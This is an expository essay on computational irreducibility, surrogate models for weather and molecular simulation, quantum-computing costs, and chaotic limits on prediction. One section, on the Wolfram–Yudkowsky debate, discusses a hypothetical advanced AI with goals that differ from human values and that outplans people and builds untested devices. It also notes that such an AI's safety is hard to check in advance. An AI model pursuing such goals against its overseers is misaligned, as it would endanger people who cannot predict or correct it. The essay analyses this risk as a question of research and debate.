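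Gorard's definition is also a problem, because it counts a computation as reducible if another machine of the same type can get the result in even one step fewer. Wolfram pointed out in 1985 that one computer can be built to do two of another's steps at once, so a definition has to ignore such savings. A machine could also have the answer to any single question built in. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye proposed a stricter definition. Roughly, a process is irreducible if every program that computes its nth state has to work through something equivalent to all the earlier states. They proved that no program can compute the nth state of such a process substantially faster than simulating it. Their definition makes the claim of irreducibility precise, but each system still needs its own proof that it qualifies.

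No general proof covers natural systems, and the partial results can be misleading. Wolfram noted in a 1985 paper that finding the lowest-energy shape of a polymer, a long chain molecule, is NP-complete. A fast method for all polymers would therefore also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known, including the travelling salesman problem of finding a short route. This does not make it hopeless to predict the shapes of proteins, which are polymers. The result concerns the worst polymers that anyone could devise, while biologists usually want to know about proteins that evolution has selected partly because they fold reliably. Wolfram also noted that when only a lengthy computation can find a system's resting state, the system itself must take correspondingly long to reach it, so a protein that folds in a millisecond is not one of the hard cases.

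### Predicting fewer details

In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that an irreducible automaton can be predictable when it is described in less detail. Using a method called coarse-graining, they grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single colour, and looked for a simpler rule that the blocks follow.

Rule 146 is an example simple enough to work through by hand. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if exactly one of its neighbours is black and the other two cells are white. A random start produces a disorderly pattern of triangles. But three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row, because the second condition never produces more than two black cells next to each other. Three steps earlier, there must have been nine black cells in a row.

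Suppose we divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block black only if all three cells are black. After three steps, a block is black if it and both its neighbours were black before, and white otherwise. A stretch of 101 black blocks therefore loses one block from each end every three steps, and after 153 steps none are left. This prediction is exact and takes almost no computation, even though the individual cells keep changing in a complicated way.

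Israeli and Goldenfeld found descriptions like this for 240 of the 256 rules, using blocks of two to four cells. Rule 110 is among them, so a system can be a universal computer and still have a predictable large-scale pattern. They found none for the other 16, which include Rule 30.

A coarse description is useful only if it keeps what the user cares about. The one for Rule 146 omits individual cells, and once all its blocks are white there is nothing more to predict. Physics has better examples, such as the pressure in the bicycle pump. An engineer designing a molecular bearing would want to know whether it turns and how much friction it has, not where each atom is after a second. Irreducibility at the level of atoms doesn't determine whether those properties follow a simple rule, so that has to be checked for each design.

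Wolfram considers whether people might only ask questions that fall within pockets of reducibility, and answers that nature often forces other questions on them. This is true of an astronomer, or of a doctor who has to treat a particular disease. It is less true of a designer who wants a machine to do a particular job and can reject mechanisms whose behaviour is hard to predict, as clockmakers did for centuries.

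### Steps, seconds and joules

Irreducibility concerns the number of steps in a process, and a computer can run those steps much faster than nature does. Some cone snails have shell patterns that resemble the patterns Rule 30 produces. Suppose a snail added one row of cells to its shell each day, following Rule 30 exactly. In ten years it would add 3,650 rows, which take about 13 million cell updates to simulate. A laptop that does a billion simple operations per second could compute every row in a fraction of a second, predicting the pattern ten years ahead without a shortcut.

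Molecular simulations, by contrast, run much slower than reality. Simulating a millisecond of a 5,000-atom protein's motion takes about 17 months on one gaming GPU, almost 50 billion times longer than the motion itself. A shortcut would be extremely valuable here. Weather forecasts are in between. The SD3 model computes ten days of weather in about 85 minutes, 170 times faster than the weather happens, because its 12-kilometre cells leave out almost everything that the air molecules do.

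These examples also show that the number of steps in a natural process is partly the modeller's choice. A protein moves continuously, unlike an automaton, which has an exact number of steps. Simulating its folding takes 10^12 steps if the programmer chooses steps of one femtosecond, and fewer if a coarser model allows longer steps. The claim that a protein's folding cannot be predicted in fewer steps than the protein itself takes therefore has no definite meaning until a step is defined.

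Irreducibility implies even less about energy use. Even if computing the billionth cell of Rule 30 takes a billion operations, a chip that is twice as energy-efficient can perform them with half the energy.

### Wolfram's test of a neural network

Wolfram also tested whether an AI could find shortcuts that people had missed. In *Can AI Solve Science?* he trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting numbers called parameters, to predict a cellular automaton whose behaviour is partly simple and partly complicated. The network had 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters, and he trained it on 32 million runs of the automaton, each 64 cells wide. It received the top half of each pattern and had to continue it.

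The network got the simple parts of the pattern mostly right. It often got the complicated parts roughly right but got the details wrong, and a small error early on led to larger ones further down. More training helped, but Wolfram thought the network probably wouldn't improve much further. He could not exclude another sudden improvement, since there had been several during training.

This result is weak evidence that the complicated parts are irreducible, since the network could also have failed because it was too small or was trained on too few examples. A row of 64 cells has 2^64 possible colourings, and 32 million examples cover about one in 600 billion of them. In an even simpler test from the same essay, a small network was trained on part of a sine wave, the curve that a weight on a spring traces over time. It reproduced that part but failed to continue it, although a sine wave has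 about the simplest shortcut possible. Wolfram expects that a network trained on many kinds of curves would have succeeded.

Repeating the automaton test with Rule 90 would help. Its patterns also look complicated from a random start, but it has a known shortcut. If the same network failed on Rule 90, its failure on the other automaton would be better evidence of the network's limits than of irreducibility.

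The test also excluded the easiest way to get the right answer, which is to run the automaton's rule. Wolfram points out that an AI that can do this will predict everything correctly, though with a great deal of computation. An AI that writes and runs programs can do it, and is then limited by how many steps it can compute, as is a human scientist with a computer.

### What Wolfram and Yudkowsky disagree about

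Wolfram's answer to whether AI can solve all of science is "inevitably and firmly no". He argues that there will always be questions that need more computation than anyone has done, and pockets of reducibility that nobody has found, though he thinks AI can help find some of them. The podcast Into the Impossible advertises its episode with him, *Are Humans Smart Enough to Understand the Universe?* (2025), with his view that even superintelligent AIs may run into hard computational limits.

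Computational irreducibility limits what anyone can do, but it does not establish where those limits lie relative to human abilities. In 1985, Wolfram used chess as an example of an intractable problem, citing the question of whether a player can always win from a given position. For chess on larger and larger boards, nobody knows a general method that avoids an enormous search. Yet a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and people have long been unable to compete with chess programs. The programs won by finding better moves than their opponents, without working out the perfect move in every position.

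Wolfram's discoveries are another example. He found Rule 30 by running all 256 rules. In the 1990s he searched very small computers for a universal one and found a candidate with two states and three colours, which was proved universal in 2007. He writes that he could never have worked it out himself. Neither search needed a shortcut for predicting what each rule would do. The computer ran many trials that each took little computation, and a designer with more computing power can run more of them.

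Wolfram discussed these questions with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in November 2024. According to the episode notes, MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens humanity's survival, mainly because its goals could differ from human values and are hard to control. Wolfram acknowledged risks but questioned whether AI systems would develop the goal-directed behaviour that Yudkowsky fears. They discussed irreducibility first in connection with the limits of intelligence and later in connection with probabilistic prediction.

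Wolfram seems to have been less impressed than Yudkowsky by the idea of a smarter machine. A listener's summary, *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk*, reports that Wolfram has long been used to computers that are smarter than he is, and that he regards the universe as smarter too. This follows from the Principle of Computational Equivalence, by which a turbulent stream computes as well as a brain. A stream has no goals, however. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the two men eventually finding common ground by discussing AIs as systems that steer towards goals, and which goals would be dangerous. On that account, an AI's power depends on how reliably it achieves its goal, which it can do without foreseeing everything that happens along the way.

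One commenter on the post suspected that Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are subject to irreducibility, and complained that Wolfram kept returning to the subject. Another said Wolfram partly conceded at the end by saying he "could be convinced". These are listeners' impressions, and most of the commenters already sided with Yudkowsky.

The first commenter is mostly right. Yudkowsky's argument requires an AI that can outplan people, and irreducibility constrains people just as much. Irreducibility would matter if the AI's plan depended on the exact behaviour of a system that it could not simulate fast enough, describe more coarsely, or replace with something more predictable. A complicated nanobot designed without any experiments might be such a case. Even then, Wolfram's 1985 paper gives observation as the alternative to simulation, so the AI could build the device and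 see what it does. In most cases, irreducibility would therefore slow such a designer rather than stop it, and the delay would depend on how long the experiments take.

Irreducibility is more of a problem for Yudkowsky's confidence about the outcome. MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, reports that he objects to the phrase "AI risk" because nobody would talk about "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth. Astronomers can predict an asteroid's collision without knowing where each fragment will land, because its path depends on a few numbers and follows well-tested laws. Yudkowsky's forecast depends on a similar pocket of reducibility in the future of AI, where the outcome is predictable even though the details aren't. Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, warns that attempts to predict how AI will develop run into irreducibility.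 If he is right, this counts equally against confident forecasts of disaster and confident forecasts of a good outcome. It also makes it harder to check that an AI is safe, because engineers may have no quicker way to learn what it will do than to run it.

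## Cheaper predictions from machine learning and quantum computers

Mathematicians found the shortcut for Rule 90 by reasoning about the rule, but engineers now get most of their shortcuts from examples. A surrogate model is a program, usually a neural network, that learns from past simulations or measurements to predict the result of a new simulation without running it. Quantum computers could save computation in a different way, by storing the state of many electrons directly.

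### How a surrogate pays for itself

Suppose a chemist needs the energies of millions of molecules, and density functional theory (DFT) takes hours for each. A surrogate replaces most of those calculations as follows:

1. Run DFT on a sample of the molecules, and store each molecule's atom positions together with its energy.
2. Give the network the positions and let it predict the energy. Its parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless.
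3. Change every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat this many times over all the examples.
4. Test the network on molecules that were not in the sample.

After that, each prediction is a fixed series of multiplications and additions, which takes a fraction of a second. Almost all the computation happens before the first use, so a surrogate saves nothing until people have used it often enough:

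uses needed = training cost ÷ (cost of one conventional prediction − cost of one surrogate prediction)

The training cost should include the cost of the examples, if someone produced them for this purpose.

Weather forecasting has the best figures to put into the formula. In *Energy-Aware Earth System Science*, Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues (2026) calculated training energy from the hardware and training times that developers published. GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, took about 2,900 kilowatt-hours to train, and Huawei's Pangu-Weather took about 62,000. A five-day GraphCast forecast uses about 0.0011 kilowatt-hours, the energy of two chatbot replies, so the last term in the formula hardly matters.

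The table uses the 85 kilowatt-hours estimated earlier for the SD3 model as the energy for a conventional forecast. SD3 has 12-kilometre grid cells, while GraphCast and Pangu-Weather have cells about 28 kilometres wide. By the cubic rule, a physics-based forecast with 28-kilometre cells would use about 7 kilowatt-hours.

| Model | Forecasts needed to save energy, compared with 12 km physics | Compared with 28 km physics |
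| --- | --- | --- |
| GraphCast | 34 | 410 |
| Pangu-Weather | 730 | 8,900 |

A weather service that makes four forecasts a day would take nine days or three and a half months, depending on the comparison, to save as much energy as was used to train GraphCast. For Pangu-Weather it would take six months or six years. The fairer comparison depends on what the forecast is for. GraphCast predicts large-scale weather patterns about as well as physics-based models with much finer grids, which favours the first column. But it doesn't provide the detail of a 12-kilometre grid for those who need it.

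*Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models* (Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues, 2026) estimated that data-driven models use 21 to 1,273 times less energy over a year than a physics-based model, including the energy for training. On the assumptions in the table's first column, GraphCast would use about 43 times less energy over a year, and Pangu-Weather only two times less. Rieutord and colleagues must therefore have assumed a physics-based model that uses more energy, or more forecasts. None of these figures includes the energy used to test abandoned designs or produce the training data.

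### Weather forecasts

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began using its own neural network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), for daily forecasts in February 2025, alongside its physics-based model. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS outperformed the physics-based model on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. In July, ECMWF added an ensemble version, which produces a set of slightly varied forecasts. If 10 out of 50 show a storm, the forecaster can put its chance at 20%. ECMWF says this version is over ten times faster than the physics-based system.

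The factor of 1,000 is the centre's own approximate figure. Colfescu and colleagues looked at six leading forecasting systems and found no published measurement of the energy any of them uses per forecast.

One standard test of weather forecast accuracy is to predict, five days ahead, the height at which air pressure falls to about half its value at sea level, because this height traces the main areas of high and low pressure. Calculated from scores given by Colfescu and colleagues, the mean squared error of GenCast, another Google DeepMind model, was about a quarter lower on this test than that of ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. In ECMWF's evaluation, the AIFS ensemble improved on the physics-based ensemble by up to 25%, but its temperature forecasts about 16 kilometres up were worse.

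*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), however, found the physics-based ensemble substantially better than AIFS at every forecast range it examined. Statistically correcting both ensembles removed much of the gap. The study appears to be the wind speed comparison that Kocsis and Baran (2026) presented at a conference, so it need not conflict with ECMWF's results for other quantities.

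AIFS still depends on physics-based simulation. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that networks like AIFS learn mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by fitting a physics-based model to observations. Each new forecast starts from a similar reconstruction of the current weather. These networks can also produce physically inconsistent results, such as a negative amount of rain, which forecasters commonly correct afterwards.

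Record-breaking weather is a harder test for a neural network because its training data contain no day hotter than the record, whereas the equations of motion still apply on such a day. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues that seemed to confirm this weakness. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third network, FuXi, underestimated how often the weather broke records and by how much, and they did worse when records were broken by larger margins.

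Van Velthoven and colleagues argue that this doesn't prove the networks cannot handle unprecedented weather. A network trained to minimise its squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. For the roll of a die, that average is 3.5. Anyone who checks this prediction only on rolls of six will find it 2.5 too low every time, even though no other single prediction has a smaller average squared error over all rolls. Zhang and colleagues had similarly checked the networks on days that turned out to be extreme.

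A fairer test scores the probability a forecast gave to a record beforehand. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven and colleagues ran this test on four AI ensembles for 2022, using scores that penalise false alarms as well as misses. The AI ensembles beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every forecast range from two to ten days, however large the margin by which the record was broken. For wind, their advantage shrank at larger margins and longer ranges. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) found the same advantage for record heat, including in a comparison with weather station data. The test in *Beyond the record* covers only one year and uses grid cells up to 170 kilometres wide, so it provides little evidence about extremes in a single valley.

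The choice of score can also reverse the ranking. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) explains that the physics-based model predicts records far more often than the networks that forecast an average. It typically scores better than they do if only the days with records count, and worse if false alarms count for more than misses. The paper finds that all the models contain similar information about extremes and that most of the difference comes from calibration, so forecasters could correct much of the difference without a new model.

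### Forces between atoms

In molecular dynamics, DFT is too slow to run at every step, and the simplest potentials are crude. A learned potential is a surrogate that uses the atoms' positions to predict energies and forces close to those DFT would give.

The largest collection of training data for molecules comes from Meta. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 140 million DFT calculations on molecules of up to 350 atoms, covering 83 elements. The calculations took billions of processor core-hours. If the total was two billion, the average calculation took 14 core-hours. At one kilowatt per 128 cores, the whole set would then have used about 16 gigawatt-hours, slightly less than a training run of 10^26 FLOP would use on H100 chips at their best efficiency.

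One nanosecond of molecular dynamics takes a million steps, so running DFT at every step for 140 nanoseconds would take 140 million calculations, about as many as the dataset required. The dataset therefore saves computation once its users together have simulated more than about 140 nanoseconds that they would otherwise have simulated with DFT, ignoring the computation needed to train and run the network. Simulating a single protein that takes a millisecond to fold would take about 7,000 times as many steps as those 140 nanoseconds.

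A 128-core machine that spent 14 core-hours on each step would take more than 12 years to simulate a nanosecond. If the large learned potential described earlier kept the same speed per atom, it could simulate a nanosecond of a 350-atom molecule in about four hours on one supercomputer node. A millisecond would still take centuries, because a learned potential reduces the computation needed for each step but not the number of steps.

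Other datasets extend the method to solids. *Zatom-2* (2026) describes OMat24, a set of about 118 million DFT calculations on materials covering 89 elements. *Open Molecular Crystals 2025 (OMC25) Dataset and Models* (2025) covers over 230,000 possible crystals built from 50,000 molecules. It is meant for predicting how molecules pack together when they crystallise, which can affect how well a drug dissolves. Chemists have to compare so many packings for each molecule that using DFT would take too much computation.

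Learned density functionals aim to improve the accuracy of DFT rather than its speed. They use a neural network for the one formula that DFT lacks, which describes how electrons avoid one another, and leave the rest of the method unchanged. The network learns from energies that chemists computed with slower, more accurate methods.

In 2025 Microsoft researchers presented a functional of this kind called Skala. Its typical error for the energy needed to pull small molecules apart into atoms was about 1 kilocalorie per mole, which chemists call chemical accuracy. At room temperature, an error of that size changes the predicted ratio between two shapes of a molecule by a factor of about five. Skala takes about as much computation as the simpler conventional functionals, so the computation still grows steeply with the number of electrons. Its accuracy on small molecules also may not carry over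 to metals or large proteins.

### The shapes of proteins

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts a protein's final shape from the order of the amino acids that make up its chain, without simulating how the chain folds.

Much of the program's information comes from evolution. It first looks up related proteins in other species. If the amino acids at positions 20 and 85 tend to change together, those positions probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to make up for a change in the other. The network combines this evidence with patterns it learned from about 170,000 known structures, then predicts the position of each atom and estimates how accurate its prediction is.

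In a blind test in 2020, teams used protein sequences to predict structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's median error for protein backbones was about 10^-10 metres, less than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. Its developers have since released predictions for over 200 million proteins.

Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips. Even at 250 watts per core, that is about 8,400 kilowatt-hours, little more than the 7,300 that one gaming GPU would use to simulate a 5,000-atom protein for a millisecond. Simulating two such proteins would therefore use more energy than the training did. A prediction for a typical protein takes minutes, while the simulation would take 17 months.

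But this calculation leaves out the cost of the training data, which DeepMind could use for free. Biologists had spent five decades measuring the known structures. By a common estimate, replacing one would cost $100,000, so replacing all 170,000 would cost $17 billion.

AlphaFold doesn't predict how a protein folds or how long folding takes. Many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, but AlphaFold usually predicts only one. It is also unreliable at predicting whether a small mutation will make a protein unstable, and some stretches of protein have no fixed shape to predict. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules such as drugs, but a good predicted fit doesn't show how strongly a drug will bind.

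Microsoft's BioEmu, published in 2025, fills part of this gap. It generates thousands of a protein's shapes an hour on one GPU, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. Microsoft trained it partly on more than 200 milliseconds of simulated molecular dynamics, which supplied information missing from the measured structures. BioEmu doesn't predict how long a protein takes to change from one shape to another.

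### Where surrogates break

A surrogate gives an answer for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data. Predictions about a protein nanobot could draw on 170,000 measured structures and billions of years of evolution, but neither these nor AlphaFold would help with a nanobot made of diamond-like carbon parts. A learned potential might do better, because it works from the surroundings of each atom, and a new machine can consist of familiar arrangements of atoms. It would be least reliable where parts rub together or a bond breaks, unless the training data included such cases.

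Climate models have the same problem. A network that forecasts tomorrow's weather can learn from decades of similar days, but there are no observations of the climate projected for 2090. Colfescu and colleagues give this as one reason AI has progressed more slowly in climate science than in weather forecasting. Some groups therefore build hybrid models, which keep physical laws such as the conservation of energy and use networks for only some processes.

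Errors can also build up over a long run. GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead, then starts from that prediction to forecast the next six hours. A ten-day forecast takes 40 such steps, while a century would take 146,000. If each step made the predicted air temperature 0.001°C too warm and nothing corrected it, the forecast would be off by 0.04°C after ten days, too little to notice, but by 146°C after a century.

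Molecular dynamics takes many more steps. If a learned potential gives one badly wrong force in a billion steps, a nanosecond test will almost certainly miss it. A millisecond simulation would contain about a thousand such errors, and a single one could tear the molecule apart.

Finally, a surrogate inherits the errors in its data. The molecular training data for the learned potentials in *UMA* (2025) all come from OMol25, which uses a single version of DFT. Even a model that reproduced that method perfectly would repeat its errors. This can matter a lot, as with FeMoco, the iron and molybdenum cluster that helps bacteria make ammonia. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, note that DFT's ranking of the cluster's possible electron arrangements depends heavily on the functional. Most earlier DFT studies also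 missed a group of arrangements that tied for the lowest energy in Zhai and colleagues' more accurate calculations.

Better data would fix this, but producing them takes a lot of computing. Zhai and colleagues used most of their computing time, about 2.8 million core-hours, on one of their methods for estimating a single energy. Producing a thousand training examples this way would take about 2.8 billion core-hours, comparable to the computing used for all of OMol25.

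### Why quantum computers suit quantum matter

A conventional computer may need to store 2^n numbers to describe the spins of n electrons, because the spins can be in a combination of all possible arrangements at once. A quantum computer needs only n qubits, the quantum version of bits, because qubits can also be in such a combination.

The smaller of the two standard models of FeMoco has 54 orbitals, the places where its electrons can be. Each orbital can hold one electron of each spin, so the model needs 108 qubits, two per orbital. A conventional computer would need to store up to 3 × 10^32 numbers to cover every combination of filled and empty positions.

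A user can't read out all those numbers, because measuring 108 qubits gives just 108 zeros and ones. Programmers therefore look for a single quantity, such as the lowest energy of the electrons. A quantum state with a definite energy behaves like a clock hand that turns faster at higher energies. In a method called phase estimation, the computer starts from a good guess at the lowest state, lets it evolve for a set time, and works out the energy from how far the hand has turned.

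*Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025) reports that one early estimate for FeMoco was 10^15 operations of the most resource-intensive kind, and that better algorithms have reduced this to 3.4 × 10^8. Each of these operations has to work almost perfectly, but physical qubits make errors far too often. Engineers therefore combine many physical qubits into one logical qubit, which makes it possible to detect and correct errors. The table gives estimates for the 54-orbital model.

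| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous design | 3.2 million | 2.7 hours |
| Low and colleagues, fewest qubits | 89,000 | under a month |
| Low and colleagues, intermediate | 200,000 | under a day |
| Low and colleagues, fastest | 2 million | 48 minutes |
| Kroell and colleagues | 6,808 | 23.6 hours |

Low, Huggins and colleagues (2026), who mostly work at Google, got their savings in *A Denser Planar Surface Code* by packing logical qubits more tightly, assuming that one operation in a thousand goes wrong. Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues (2026) work mostly at the French company Alice & Bob, whose cat qubits rarely suffer one of the two main kinds of error. The lowest figure in their paper, *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits*, assumes that this error is almost absent, at about one in 10^16. If it happens once in 10^11, they need about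 12,100 qubits.

### A conventional computer got there first

In January 2026, Zhai and colleagues used conventional computers to estimate the energy of the larger, 76-orbital FeMoco model. They found that its lowest-energy state is close to one of many fairly simple arrangements, so the problem is largely to rank them. They generated 78,750 starting guesses, discarded most of them using methods that need little computation, and applied more demanding methods to the best few. They extrapolated the results to estimate the exact energy to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole.

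They estimate that the main calculations would take under a minute on the Frontier supercomputer running at its full rate, and that a calculation without extrapolation would take 22.9 hours. For the same model, *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026) cites 8.6 hours on a quantum computer with 4.5 million physical qubits. The extrapolation has no guaranteed error bound, so a quantum computer could still provide a useful check. Kroell and colleagues now use FeMoco to compare quantum designs, without claiming that it demonstrates an advantage over conventional machines.

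The quantum machines of 2026 are far too small for either version. Quantinuum's Helios has 98 qubits. Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* reports that Helios's logical memory had about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds of error checking, compared with 772 for Google's 105-qubit Willow chip. This took up to 37 physical qubits per logical qubit, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026), so Helios has room for two logical qubits. A simple operation between two logical qubits failed about seven times in 100,000. Kroell and colleagues' calculation takes two billion demanding operations, and about 140,000 would fail at that rate.

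IBM has used more logical qubits with less computation, running experiments with up to 70 logical qubits and 438 "hard" operations, according to OKDIARIO's *IBM, Oak Ridge y AMD estrenan una plataforma con 120 qubits*. The United States Department of Energy is offering up to $215 million in a competition to reach 100 logical qubits and 100,000 such operations by the end of 2028. Neither IBM nor its partner defines a hard operation precisely. If hard operations correspond to the resource-intensive operations in the FeMoco estimates, a machine that met the target would still fall short of the number required by a factor of more than 3,000.

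### Why quantum computers cannot skip ahead

A quantum computer removes the need to store 2^n numbers, but it still has to follow the system through time. Physicists describe a system's energy with a mathematical object called the Hamiltonian, H, and calculate how the system changes from it. The no-fast-forwarding theorem says that no quantum method can simulate every system for a time t with less work than this:

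work ≥ a constant × t × the size of H

The size of H is roughly the largest energy the system can have, and it limits how fast the system can change. Twice as much simulated time therefore takes at least about twice as much computation.

*On the Impossibility of General Parallel Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonian Simulation* (2023) attributes the original proof to a 2007 paper, which used the problem of deciding whether a string of n bits has an odd or even number of 1s. Even a quantum computer has to look up the bits a number of times proportional to n. The proof turns this problem into a simulation:

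1. Build two parallel tracks with n + 1 positions each, and put a particle at the start of the first track.
2. Let the particle switch tracks wherever the string has a 1 and stay on its track wherever it has a 0. For the string 1011 it switches three times.
3. After a time proportional to n, the particle reaches the end. It is on the second track if the number of 1s is odd, as it is here, and on the first if it is even.

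No computer can predict the final state of every system of this kind in far fewer than n steps, because it could not look up enough of the bits to get the answer.

*Lower Bounds for Unitary Property Testing with Proofs and Advice* (2024) reaches the same result with an argument that resembles comparing two clocks. If the clocks run at almost the same speed, nobody can tell them apart until they have run for a long time. Similarly, two nearly identical quantum systems take a long time to tell apart, but a computer that could fast-forward them would distinguish them sooner than is possible.

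These proofs count operations, so they don't rule out finishing sooner by running many processors in parallel. *On the Impossibility of General Parallel Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonian Simulation* argues that, under certain assumptions, no general method can do this. *Hamiltonian simulation for low-energy states with optimal time dependence* (2024) shows that restricting the simulation to low energies doesn't help in general either. *Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonians and Exponentially Precise Measurements* (2016) proves that a general method for making enormous jumps ahead in time would let quantum computers quickly solve every problem that needs only a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes now, something few computer scientists believe is possible.

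The theorem is about methods that work for every system in a broad class. Like the results on cellular automata, it doesn't settle whether a particular system, such as a useful protein or catalyst, has a shortcut. *Fast-forwarding quantum evolution* (2021) studies classes of systems that do have shortcuts. Particles that don't interact are an example, because each can be calculated separately with a formula.

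Finding an energy to the precision Kroell and colleagues use means simulating the electrons for about 24 femtoseconds, because greater precision requires a longer simulation. Their machine would need almost a day for this. At the same rate, simulating a millisecond would take about 100 million years, so a long simulation would be infeasible without a faster method.

### How much of the cost argument remains

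Designers can answer many of their questions with a feasible amount of computation. They can learn the shape of a typical protein without simulating a trillion steps, and a weather service can forecast the next ten days without using a supercomputer to step the atmosphere through them. The FeMoco calculation shows that an apparently exponential problem can become manageable on conventional computers once someone understands its structure. These results don't contradict any theorem, because each method is limited in either generality or detail.

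For a new kind of design, whether a surrogate saves energy depends on how often the designer will use it. Suppose an existing learned potential needs 10,000 more DFT calculations to cover a new family of materials. At 14 core-hours each, they would use about 1,100 kilowatt-hours. The surrogate would make up for this after replacing DFT for 10,000 steps, or 10 picoseconds of simulation, so a designer comparing a thousand variants would break even almost at once. It wouldn't help someone who needs one very accurate energy for one unusual molecule, because calculating the training data would take more computation than calculating the answer.

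The argument is strongest for slow processes in unfamiliar systems. To find out whether a molecular machine will still work after one second, a designer using a learned potential has to simulate 10^15 steps, and quantum computers offer no general way to skip those steps. A surrogate that predicted the outcome directly would need examples of similar machines that had run for a second, which don't exist for a new kind of machine until someone builds one.

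## Chaos, missing data and the need for experiments

Even a computer of unlimited speed would need to know a system's starting state. In a chaotic system, small errors in the measured starting state grow exponentially, so a prediction eventually fails even if the computer applies exact rules at every step. In other cases, the answer depends on a fact nobody has measured. More computation solves neither problem, whereas with irreducibility the only obstacle is the number of steps.

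### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, used pinball to show how quickly chaos destroys a prediction. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, imagines a ball that bounces between three round disks without friction. Each disk has radius R, and the gap between any two is at least L. He compares two shots that differ very slightly in aim:

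1. Let b be how far off-centre the ball is heading when it approaches a disk. It hits the disk where the surface is tilted by an angle θ, with b = R sin θ.
2. If the second shot is off by a further tiny distance db, it hits where the tilt differs by dθ = db / (R cos θ). This is at least db / R, because a cosine is never more than 1.
3. The ball bounces off like light off a mirror, so a difference of dθ in the tilt turns its path by 2 dθ.
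4. By the time the balls reach the next disk, they have travelled at least L, so their paths are at least 2L dθ apart, which is at least (2L / R) × db.

If R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, then 2L / R = 5, so each bounce makes the uncertainty at least five times larger.

| Bounces | Uncertainty in the ball's position |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1 nanometres, the width of an atom |
| 3 | 12.5 nanometres |
| 6 | 1.6 micrometres |
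| 9 | 0.2 millimetres |
| 12 | 2.4 centimetres |

After 12 bounces the uncertainty is larger than a disk's radius, so one ball could hit the next disk in the centre while the other misses it. The factor of five is slightly too low, because step 4 ignores the distance db that already separates the balls when they leave the disk. Including it gives a factor of at least six, so the prediction fails about one bounce sooner.

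Heninger argues that nobody could predict more than 12 bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from locating the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. But a pinball is heavy enough that the principle allows a precision more than ten million times finer than that, assuming an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second. Because the error grows fivefold with each bounce, this would extend the prediction from 12 bounces to about 22. In practice, the surfaces of the ball and disks are rough on the scale of atoms, so 12 is more realistic.

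### How far ahead anyone can predict

The same reasoning gives a formula for any system in which errors grow at a steady exponential rate λ:

prediction time = (1 / λ) × ln (largest acceptable error ÷ starting error)

For the pinball, λ is ln 5, or 1.61 per bounce. If a camera locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error in the predicted position reaches 2 centimetres after about three bounces. With a camera a million times more precise, it takes about 12 bounces. Each tenfold improvement in precision adds only 1.4 bounces, so *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes the returns to precision as logarithmic. A superintelligence with better instruments could predict the eighth bounce better than people can, but it could not predict the thirtieth.

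Weather is the best-studied example. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. Errors in their early computer model doubled every five days. In 1969 Edward Lorenz gave a reason to expect a firmer limit, which was that errors in small swirls of air grow faster than errors in large ones and then spread to the large ones.

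By Kolmogorov's reasoning about turbulence, a swirl half as wide turns over in about 0.63 of the time. If measuring swirls half as wide as before extends weather forecasts by one day, halving the width again adds only 0.63 days, and the next halving adds 0.4 days. The total gain cannot exceed 2.7 days, however fine the measurements become. In the pinball formula, by contrast, every tenfold improvement in precision adds the same amount of forecast time. Lorenz's model left out important atmospheric processes, as he later acknowledged, so it is more useful for illustrating the limit than for estimating it.

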